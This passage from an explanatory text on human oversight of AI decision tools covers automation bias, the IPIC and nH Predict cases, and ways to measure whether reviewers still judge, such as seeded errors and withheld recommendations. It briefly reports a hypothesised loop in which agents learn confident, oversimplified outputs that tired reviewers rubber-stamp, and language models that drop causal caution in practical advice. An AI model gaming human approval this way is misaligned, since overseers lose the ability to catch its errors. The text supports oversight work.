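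After a model update, the team has to *recalibrate*, which means checking what the new scores correspond to in practice. Suppose the new model gives 1,000 past claims a probability of about 8%, but thorough inquiries found 120 of them wrong. The true figure is 12%, so an unchanged cut-off would let the software pay claims that the director had wanted an officer to read. The developers can correct the conversion from scores to probabilities, then use the fixed set of past claims to compare referrals and misses with the approved figures. The office should keep the old model until they have finished.

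To recalibrate and to estimate expected misses, the office needs to know about claims that the model would not flag for review, and it can learn this only by reviewing some of them at random. The monthly sample of 100 claims suggested earlier, to keep the model from learning only from its own advice, could also serve this purpose.

A random sample of 100 claims a month takes time to become informative. If 80 of the 9,586 claims below the cut-off are wrong, the sample would contain none of them in more than two months out of five, so a month with no wrong claims is no reason for confidence. Over a year, officers would find about ten wrong claims in 1,200, which would suggest that roughly 40 to 150 are missed each month. They could learn about the effect of changing the cut-off faster by also sampling the 726 claims that the change removed from their queue. About one in 18 of those is wrong,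 so 100 reviews should find five or six.

The sampling also takes time from reviewing referrals, the work that led the office to raise the cut-off. If 100 of the 420 monthly reviews go to random claims, only 320 remain for referrals, and the director must hire someone or accept still more misses. Sampling only near the cut-off, where most of the doubtful claims are, would save time, but it could miss a new kind of fraud that the model scores close to zero.

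## How screens, targets and workload turn review into acceptance

An officer can receive every marked claim and keep the right to reject each recommendation, yet still stop making the decisions. In the first month, the officer reads each file closely and finds that the model is usually right. By the sixth month, the officer opens the file, glances at the recommendation and approves it, although no manager asked for this.

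This habit is usually called automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. They explained unchecked reliance on automated advice by the way people divide limited attention, and found it most pronounced when people had a lot else to do. If they are right, an office can strengthen or weaken the habit by changing its screens, targets and workloads, even with the same officers.

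### When a check is worth the officer's effort

Suppose an officer checks a recommendation only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected effort. Let p be the chance that a check finds an error, V the value the officer places on correcting one, c the effort of reading the file, and r the extra effort of rejecting a recommendation instead of accepting it. The officer spends c on every file but r only after finding an error, so a check is worthwhile when

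p × V > c + p × r

In the benefits office, suppose 10% of "investigate" recommendations are wrong and a careful reading reveals 80% of those errors, so p is 8%. Reading takes 8 minutes, and rejecting the recommendation takes another 15. The officer would spend up to 180 minutes to prevent one wrongful suspension. The expected benefit of reading is 14.4 minutes (8% of 180) and the expected effort is 9.2 minutes (8 plus 8% of 15), so the officer reads the file. Each row below changes one thing from that starting point.

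| Change | Expected benefit (minutes) | Expected effort (minutes) | Does the officer check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 9.2 | Yes |
| A new screen spreads the file over six tabs, so reading takes 14 minutes | 14.4 | 15.2 | No |
| A longer form makes each rejection take 45 minutes | 14.4 | 11.6 | Yes |
| A daily target makes every minute feel twice as costly | 14.4 | 18.4 | No |
| The office gives no credit for errors caught, and V falls to 90 minutes | 7.2 | 9.2 | No |
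| A better model is wrong only 5% of the time | 7.2 | 8.6 | No |

The more accurate model can therefore produce worse results. Of 500 marked claims, the old model gets 50 wrong and officers catch 40 of those, so ten claimants wrongly lose their payments. The new model gets only 25 wrong, and a test of the model alone would show that errors had halved. But nobody is checking its decisions, so all 25 claimants wrongly lose their payments.

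The longer rejection form has a smaller effect than one might expect because the officer rarely has to fill it in, but it matters more after the officer has read the file. An officer who sees a one-in-five chance that the recommendation is wrong would spend up to 36 minutes acting on that doubt, and so would reject the recommendation if the form took 15 minutes but accept it if the form took 45. A burdensome form mainly discourages officers from acting on mild doubts, and they still correct obvious errors.

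V is how much the officer values the correction. A claimant facing eviction would value it much more, but that affects the officer's behaviour only if the officer shares the claimant's view or the office rewards officers for acting on it.

Real officers don't do this arithmetic, and they may skip a check just because they are tired. The model is still useful for predicting whether a change will make them check more or less. It also helps a design team notice that a faster screen, a daily target and a more accurate AI model can all reduce checking, although the team would probably regard each as an improvement.

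### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool to recommend enforcement action against migrants, such as preparing to remove someone from the country. IPIC applies fixed rules rather than machine learning. The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted training manuals for the tool through a freedom of information request and analysed them in its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025).

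A caseworker can accept a recommendation, reject it or, under most sets of rules, put it on hold. To reject one, the caseworker must choose a reason from a drop-down menu, which includes "reason not listed", and may add an explanation in a text box. According to the manuals, the Home Office collects these reasons to find faults in the rules or the data. That is sensible, but because accepting requires no reason, the Home Office learns nothing about why staff accept.

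Under several sets of rules, caseworkers have five days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. When IPIC recommends removing someone, staff therefore have less time to reconsider the decision that exposes that person to enforcement. Other rules set different periods. For people whose EU Settlement Scheme applications failed, the tool acts on the caseworker's choice when the next weekly batch arrives.

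Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" and argues that they encourage staff to approve recommendations without scrutiny, especially when the Home Office is trying to clear a backlog. Under the effort model, a menu that takes a few seconds to complete would barely change whether a caseworker reads the file. The menu could still matter if caseworkers expect a manager to see their reasons for rejecting, because accepting a recommendation records no reason that anyone could question. Caseworkers who reject also have to update other databases so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. But the Home Office says staff must enter accepted actions in its main casework systems too, so it is unclear which choice takes longer overall.

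A Home Office evaluation of the tool reported an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems. Privacy International treats this as a warning sign, but it might also mean that IPIC chose more suitable cases. The evaluation's disclosed summary does not show which explanation is right. The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often, which suggests that even the required reasons gave the Home Office little information.

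The same complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, a clearer example of how a form can narrow a decision. The tool helped caseworkers review every quarter whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It could recommend keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracking device, but it could not recommend ending the tracking and had no form for recording that result. Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 reviews. It kept 1,542 people on ankle tags, moved 210 to handheld devices and ended monitoring for 16, or 0.9%. Without figures for similar reviews done by hand, nobody can tell how much the tool contributed to this result. But a caseworker who thought tracking was unjustified had to find another way to record that conclusion.

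The Home Office says it stopped using the tag tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved work. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter that referred to a recommendation from an automated support tool.

The Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a person reviews each one, and that the department encourages staff to reject those they consider inappropriate. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that the programme saves staff from searching for the next record to work on. In a November 2024 freedom of information ruling, the ICO said IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool. It did not rule on whether caseworkers' review was adequate, and it treated compliance with data protection law as a separate matter.

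Privacy International filed its complaint on that separate matter on 18 August 2025, arguing among other things that the review may be too superficial to count legally as human involvement. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the group asks the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data through both tools, or at least to bring them into line with the law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating. At the end of May 2026, the group's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no outcome.

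The manuals show what caseworkers are asked to do on screen, but not how long they spend on a file or what targets they have. An earlier analysis, Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, refers to "punishing targets" without giving figures. The American case of nH Predict offers more detail about targets but less about screens.

### nH Predict and the target of agreement

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. In November 2023 the news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's predictions and later tightened this to 1%.

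Such a target leaves little room for judgement. Suppose an employee handles 50 patients and the tool predicts a stay of 20 days for each, or 1,000 days in total. A 1% margin is ten days. One patient who needs ten extra days would use it all, and any further extension would require shortening another patient's stay. A target for agreement penalises the employee for acting on what a check finds, while a target for the number of files only makes it harder to find time for checking.

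Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota the same month. They allege that the company used the tool to override doctors' judgement, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from its predictions. They also allege that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. The 90% figure can't be used as the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate matters for the effort model because employees seldom learn they were wrong if almost nobody appeals, so they may come to think errors are rare.

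UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plan had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the families could argue that leaving decisions to an algorithm broke that promise. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. But the ruling shows that an organisation's description of its reviewers can become a contractual promise, and that if a company promised independent judgement, evidence that it set a target for reviewers to agree with the algorithm would be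 hard to explain.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Doctors follow wrong advice even after training in how to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to assess AI output critically. They were given six written cases and advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, and the other received deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

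The sample was small and the patients were fictional. The comparison group received correct advice, so the experiment measured the harm of wrong advice compared with correct advice. It did not show how either group would have done without advice.

In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant was right. In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Among people who consulted it, the effect size was 0.81 on Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions and conventionally counts 0.8 as large. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

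As a rough calculation from those figures, if the assistant were right in a share a of the puzzles, people would gain on average when 25 × a exceeded 15 × (1 − a), or when a was above 37.5%. An office's average results could therefore improve with a fairly poor assistant even while staff followed many of its mistakes. The exact threshold would not carry over to benefits claims, because the participants were not professionals and the puzzles were short.

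Professionals resist wrong advice more often when they have already formed a view. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such errors more frequent, but it appeared to make them worse.

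A tool's wording can also hide reasons to check its advice. Okumura gave four language models the same statistics, which showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. When he asked for an academic assessment, the models expressed suitable caution in 91.7% to 100% of answers. When he asked for practical advice, the figure fell to between 6.7% and 18.3%. A short request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in at least 71.4% of cases. He did not test how readers respond, and he used only six scenarios about AI in companies. But an officer who receives only the practical answer would see little sign of doubt and might well underestimate p.

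Repeated use may add to the effect. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that in his research, tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, and that this reliance later made people worse at detecting even obvious errors. His article gives no sample or effect size, so it can't show how quickly the change occurs.

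*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers who supervise AI agents, criticises the field for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or on theory. This limits the evidence, because officers with hundreds of real claims and a manager to satisfy may perform worse than volunteers with six cases, or better, since a mistake would harm somebody.

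### Judging before seeing the advice

An officer who records a view before the recommendation appears has to read the file first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, partly because the first answer people see tends to influence their own. An auditor can also compare the recorded view with the final decision.

This remedy has some of the best experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people as one of three ways to make users think before they accept advice. Together, the three reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing only an explanation. Users rated lowest the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an office that chose its screen by a staff satisfaction survey might reject the one that worked best.

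Professionals may also become too attached to their first answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The office would therefore need to measure both how many errors its officers catch and how much correct advice they start to reject.

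In the benefits office, recording a view might take one minute per claim, or about eight hours a month for 500 marked claims. Reading those files at eight minutes each takes another 67 hours. Most of the 75 hours the remedy requires would therefore be spent on reading that the office had assumed its officers were already doing.

### Equal effort to accept and reject

Asking officers for a reason with every suspension decision seems better than never asking, since they must already cite a document from the file. If choosing a document takes ten seconds, doing so for 490 acceptances a month would take about 80 minutes.

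The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians who received automatic reminders. The more reminders they received, the less likely they were to accept them. Fatigue led to rejection there because dismissing a reminder was easier. In an office where accepting is easier, the same fatigue would probably lead to acceptance. The study suggests that the effort each option takes influences what tired people choose, but it did not test what happens when both take equal effort. Officers might also learn to pick the first document on the list every time.

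### Explanations

Explanations help when they make the output easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested an effort model much like the one above in five studies with 731 people, mostly using mazes. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify. They made little difference when checking the explanation took about as much work as solving the maze. Spatola draws the same lesson for public offices and adds that people also need a reason to scrutinise the output.

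For the better benefits model in the table, a useful explanation would put the two conflicting income records side by side. If that cut reading from eight minutes to two, the expected effort would fall to 2.6 minutes, below the expected benefit of 7.2, and the officer would start checking again. If the officer had to read a paragraph of fluent reasons as well as the file, checking would take more effort and become less likely. The paragraph could also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong too.

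The side-by-side display saves the office six minutes a claim by letting the software choose which evidence the officer sees. However, an officer who checks only the two records on the screen may miss a third document that explains the difference between them.

### Workload limits

Reviewers need enough time to do what the office asks of them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on designing software around AI agents, notes that review can deteriorate when approval requests come too often or leave too little time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes limiting each reviewer's load, with a separate limit for each level of risk. If requests exceed a limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

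The limit of 60 claims a day, suggested earlier as an operating condition for the benefits office, is too high. It leaves seven minutes for each claim in a seven-hour day, but this example assumes that reading a claim takes eight, so an officer who did nothing else could read only 52. The office should set the limit from measured reading times and revise it when files grow longer.

Workload limits are expensive because they use as much staff time as they protect, and there is little direct evidence of how many errors a given limit prevents. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not make pathologists abandon correct views more often. More time may therefore help less than hoped if officers see the recommendation first and have no reason to doubt it.

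Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions into a single review to save reviewers' attention. This could work for an AI agent's changes to one program, where seeing them together helps a reviewer understand each one. Grouping forty unrelated benefit claims would only bring back bulk approval, because reading one claim doesn't help a reviewer understand the others.

### Protecting people who override

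Reviewers who expect trouble for disagreeing with a tool have a good reason to accept its output. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to reward careful review, drop output targets that discourage it, and stop people from giving approvals they benefit from. The Allegheny County screeners' difficulty with mistaken mandatory labels, described earlier, is consistent with this advice but doesn't prove it.

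Rewards alone may not be enough. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them how they had done. Results improved, but people were still less accurate when the assistant was wrong. Paying for accuracy is also easier with puzzles than with benefit claims, where the office may not know the right answer for months.

Protecting officers from punishment for rejecting recommendations takes no time away from cases, although managers lose a convenient measure. Managers still need a way to deal with an officer who rejects sound recommendations out of carelessness or prejudice. A second officer could examine a random sample of acceptances and rejections under the same standard, so that rejecting a recommendation does not make scrutiny more likely. No experiment described here isolates the benefit of such protection. The argument for it is that fear of punishment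 gives officers a reason to accept recommendations, and that punishing people for using a power the office says they have would be hard to defend.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that any single remedy is enough, because they think supervising a system makes people worse at supervising it. They start from the "ironies of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators practise less and know less about the current situation, yet they must still step in when something unusual happens. AI agents make supervision harder because they produce plans and intermediate steps faster than anyone can read them. Users approve one request after another until they stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

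Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that tired people approve quickly, which would weaken review further. They present this as a risk and do not report having observed the whole loop. Their paper is a review that argues for a position and contains no new measurements.

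They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This reply is weaker for a benefits model, because its officers see one recommendation at a time and could learn its typical errors if somebody told them about each mistake.

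However, there is a good deal of evidence that advice helps. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people with AI did substantially better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. People overruled good advice or followed bad advice often enough to lose part of what the AI could have contributed.

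The MASAI breast screening trial in Sweden assigned about 106,000 women either to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Results published in 2025 showed 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. The AI also determined which scans only one radiologist would read, so its role went beyond advice. The trial therefore supports the division of work it tested, including some delegation to the AI, but it can't show that radiologists caught the AI's errors.

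People may get better results with a tool while their skills without it weaken. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of those done before the centres introduced an AI tool and 22.4% of those done afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a busier schedule may explain some of the drop. The finding fits Mitchell and colleagues' concern, but the study measured doctors working without AI rather than doctors checking its output.

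The benefits office needs to maintain its officers' skill as well as average accuracy, because it has promised that an officer will judge every suspension, including when the model is wrong or switched off. An office that cared only about average accuracy could reasonably accept some loss of skill in return for better results. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, along with breaks and rotation between tasks. Officers already investigate 100 random claims each month without seeing a recommendation, which would provide some of that practice if the office shares the claims among all its officers instead of giving them to one specialist.

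## Measuring whether the tool still only advises

An office can pass every release check without knowing whether its officers still judge the claims themselves. Much of the evidence is already in its records of recommendations, decisions and the time each officer spent. Asking officers whether they like the tool would be a poor substitute. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that conversations with the AI assistant Claude received higher approval ratings when they had more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. These were private chats, not decisions about claims, but the finding suggests that people can be satisfied with a tool that is taking over their judgement.

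### What the override rate can show

The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers don't follow. It is easy to calculate but hard to interpret alone. A rate of 0.5% could mean that the tool is nearly always right or that nobody reads the files.

The override rate says more once the office also knows how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the benefits model makes 10,000 recommendations a month and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. Officers depart from 0.5%, or 50. Even if every departure corrected a real error, officers let 450 errors through. In general:

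share of errors corrected ≤ override rate / error rate

Here the limit is 0.5/5, or a tenth. The true share may be lower, because officers sometimes replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. As with training labels, the error rate has to come from inquiries into a random sample of claims, not from officers' decisions.

An officer who has seen few recommendations may be reviewing them properly and still never override the tool. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, an officer who sees 50 has about a 60% chance of meeting no error. Over 500 recommendations, the chance falls below 1%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that builds and tests software, concludes that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, which is too strong when that person has seen few recommendations.

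A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, so someone also has to read a sample of the cases. An overall override rate can also hide poor review of one kind of outcome. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, describes how a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's whole profile but reject another with a click because of a low automated score. The benefits office should therefore calculate separate rates for "pay" and "investigate".

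It also has to decide what counts as an override. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible computer intrusions. An AI agent gathered evidence on an alert and drafted a report, and an analyst then filed the final version. The researchers compared the agent's logs with the filed reports for 108 alerts:

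| What the analyst kept | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some or all of the draft's text | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) | 72 | 67% |
| The recommended action, or the advice to do nothing | 74 | 69% |

The override rate is 9% if a manager checks only whether analysts reused the agent's text, but 31% if the manager checks whether they kept its recommendations. In all 34 cases where the recommendation changed, the analyst deleted a proposed action and recommended none. No analyst added an action that the agent had left out, so these overrides give no reason to think that anyone would notice if the agent wrongly dismissed a real attack.

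The analysts clearly used their own judgement, but the study can't show how good it was because nobody checked the verdicts independently. In seven cases the agent's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign", and the researchers considered only one of these a clear error by the agent. Use of the agent was also voluntary, three analysts handled 100 of the 108 alerts, and the researchers had built the agent themselves.

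*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes recording whether an override refines the output or replaces the decision. An officer who rewrites a letter but still suspends the payment has improved the wording, so the office should not count the edit as a disagreement with the model.

### Seeded errors

A more direct test is to plant recommendations that the office knows are wrong and count how many the officers accept. For each of these *seeded errors*, a tester invents a claim whose documents show that everything is in order and attaches the recommendation "investigate". If an officer approves a suspension, the software records an acceptance and blocks the order. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends stopping test actions before they have consequences.

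The basic measure is simple:

acceptance rate = seeded errors accepted / seeded errors shown

If officers accept none, their true acceptance rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the chance that they reject n seeded errors in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 60 trials and no acceptances, the bound is 4.9%. One acceptance raises it to 7.7%. With ten trials and no acceptances, the bound is 26%, so the office can't judge an individual officer from so few tests.

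The test also needs sound recommendations, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The difference of 34 percentage points is a better measure than the catch rate alone, since someone who objected at random would score about zero. Experts caught 29% of the ratings that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out, so an office that planted only obvious errors would overestimate how well its officers catch mistakes. It should base the planted errors on mistakes the tool has made.

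Some other fields routinely use seeded errors. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite American airport security, which inserts fake weapons into screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results. They want AI companies to run similar tests on the staff who review AI agents' work, and report that no company has yet run one or shared one publicly. In Britain, the ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option.

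Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests probably overstate real performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. If so, the 4.9% bound is too optimistic for ordinary claims. Planting five errors a month among 500 marked claims would make them hard to spot as tests and would give 60 in a year. Reviewing those 60 files at eight minutes each would take officers about eight hours.

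The test deceives staff, so the office should tell them beforehand that it plants errors, though not when. It should use the results to improve screens and workloads, not to punish individuals, because staff who fear punishment would learn to look for tests. Invented claimants are safer than wrong recommendations on real claims, because if the block failed on a real claim, someone could be left unable to pay the rent. The office must keep the invented claims out of its statistics and the model's training data.

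### Withholding the recommendation

Seeded errors can't show how much the tool changes ordinary decisions. To measure that, the office hides the recommendation in a random sample of claims, while the software records what it would have shown. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment. The office can then calculate:

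influence = agreement when shown − agreement when hidden

Suppose officers follow 98% of the "investigate" recommendations they see. If they also suspend payment in 96% of the marked claims where the recommendation is hidden, they would mostly have reached the same result alone. If they suspend payment in only 60% of those claims, seeing the recommendation changes the outcome in at least 38 of every 100 marked claims. Comparing the two rates distinguishes reliance from independent agreement, which the 98% figure in the discussion of SCHUFA could not do.

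A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how far agreement and influence can differ. Researchers randomised whether a judge received a risk assessment before deciding on bail. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the judge followed the assessment's recommendation in nearly 70% of cases. Yet an analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the assessment had little overall effect on the decisions. In most of the cases where the judge followed the recommendation, the decision would therefore probably have been the same without it.

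Small differences take many cases to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two agreement rates, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 60% to 70%, the office needs 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 claims in each group. A few dozen claims would be enough to detect a gap as wide as 60% to 98%.

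The 100 random claims that officers already investigate each month without a recommendation would contain only about five marked ones, so it would take almost six years to collect 350. The office needs to sample marked claims separately. It should mix these with unmarked claims, because an officer who receives only suspicious files can guess the hidden recommendation.

The main ethical problem is that some claimants may get a worse decision. Claimants whose officers don't see the tool's advice are harmed if the tool helps, and the other claimants are harmed if it misleads officers. An experiment is easiest to defend while the office doesn't know whether the tool helps or misleads, and it should stop once that is clear.

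Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, measured a score's influence on admissions officers without withholding it from them. At a selective American university in 2022, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. Because the researchers considered it unethical to show some applicants' less favourable score on purpose, they built two models of similar accuracy and chose at random which model's score to display. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. For these applicants, showing the higher score was estimated to increase the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

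The result is encouraging but doesn't rule out some influence. The standard error was 0.33 points, so the data are compatible with an effect of about one point, compared with an admission rate of only about 4% for these applicants. The university also never used the scores as thresholds. The experiment measured how much the particular score mattered, but seeing any score at all may also have had an effect.

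The benefits office could use this method when it retrains its model. In the earlier example, the old and new versions disagreed about 300 claims a month. If tests found the two versions equally accurate, the office could choose at random which version's recommendation to show for each of those claims and compare how often officers suspended payment.

Long use complicates any such comparison. An officer who has worked with the tool for two years may decide differently without it than an officer who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi therefore define four effects:

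| Effect | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Global | Always having the tool with never having it |
| Immediate | Having it for the first time with never having it |
| Habituation | Always having it with having it for the first time |
| Skilling | Losing it after long use with never having had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Hiding the recommendation on a few claims measures roughly the global effect minus the skilling effect. Suppose officers decide 80% of claims correctly with the tool, would have decided 70% correctly if they had never had it, and now decide only 60% correctly when its recommendation is hidden. The tool has improved accuracy by ten points, but the comparison would show a gain of twenty, because it counts the officers' lost skill as a benefit.

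Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose giving some people the tool throughout, giving others none, and starting or stopping it for the rest at different times. A benefits office with three officers is too small for this, but a national agency could do it. The experiment itself can also change behaviour, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). Officers who notice that recommendations sometimes disappear may start to read more carefully.

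### Time per case

The office can also compare the time an officer spends on a file with the least time in which anyone could read it:

minimum time = words in the file / fastest plausible reading speed

At a generous 600 words a minute, an officer needs at least four minutes to read a 2,400-word file, so one who approves a suspension after 90 seconds has not read the whole file. The office can report the share of approvals made in less than the minimum reading time. It can also calculate the most files officers could have read in a month. If they spent 20 hours on 500 files of this length, they had time to read at most 300.

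Slow approvals are weak evidence of careful checking, since the officer may have been on the telephone. Some fast approvals are justified, for instance when the officer read the same file the day before. The minimum review time also changes with the screen. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their agent saved its most frequent users 30% to 50% of the time per alert, compared with the times analysts reported for manual work. Timing records alone can't show how much of such a saving comes from faster evidence gathering and how much from less checking.

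If managers turn the minimum into a target, officers will leave the file open until the four minutes have passed. Timing people to the second is also intrusive. The office could report times by team and examine individual records only when another measure suggests a problem.

Sometimes the records show that the time available for review is shorter than a competent reviewer needs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that the organisation should then treat the action as delegated to the machine, within set limits, rather than put it in an approval queue.

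### What the log has to contain

Most systems record that an officer approved something and when. That is too little for any of these measures. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) treats a human decision as evidence and would record the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. The benefits office needs a few more entries:

| Log entry | Example | Why the office needs it |
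|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed | "Investigate", score 84, two income records | To know what the officer could have relied on |
| Whether it hid the recommendation | No | To measure influence |
| Model version and threshold | Version 7, cut-off 80 | To separate a change in the tool from a change in officers |
| Who saw it, and when | Officer 12, opened 10:02, decided 10:11 | To measure time per case |
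| What the officer decided, and why | Suspend; payslip contradicts the claim | To count overrides and check reasons |
| What followed | £600 payment stopped on 14 March | To match the effect to an approval |
| What an inquiry later found | Claim was sound | To estimate the tool's errors |

Officers should not be able to see which claims are tests, so that marker belongs in a separate file.

A secure log can still be useless for this purpose. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes that a tamper-evident log may prove that nobody altered a record but not show what fact the record establishes. For example, an unaltered line reading "approved 10:11" can't show whether the officer saw the claimant's payslip.

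The office can check its log by writing down an auditor's questions and trying to answer them from the records alone. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for AI agents, tried this with six questions. An ordinary log of admitted and rejected requests was enough to answer two, while the system's own decision record was enough to answer all six. The system's designers chose the questions, which partly explains the result, but the exercise is easy to repeat with an outsider's questions.

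### Matching effects to authorisations

The payments service should reject any suspension without an approval, but the office needs a way to discover that something has bypassed it. It can start from the effects and work backwards. The list of effects must come from a source that the suspected software doesn't control, such as the file of payments that goes to the bank:

```
for each payment due today that is missing from the bank file:
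    find approvals with
        the same claim, action and amount
        a time before the payment stopped
        an expiry after the payment stopped
        no earlier match
    if there is exactly one: record the match
    otherwise: raise an alarm
```

Suppose 10,000 payments are due over a month and the bank files contain 9,480. Of the 520 missing payments, 490 match an officer's approval and 30 do not. Some of the 30 may have innocent causes, such as a closed bank account, but each cause should have its own record. Those without one may have been stopped through a hidden route that the graph search missed. If the office runs the comparison before each file leaves for the bank, it can put these payments back before the claimants lose money.

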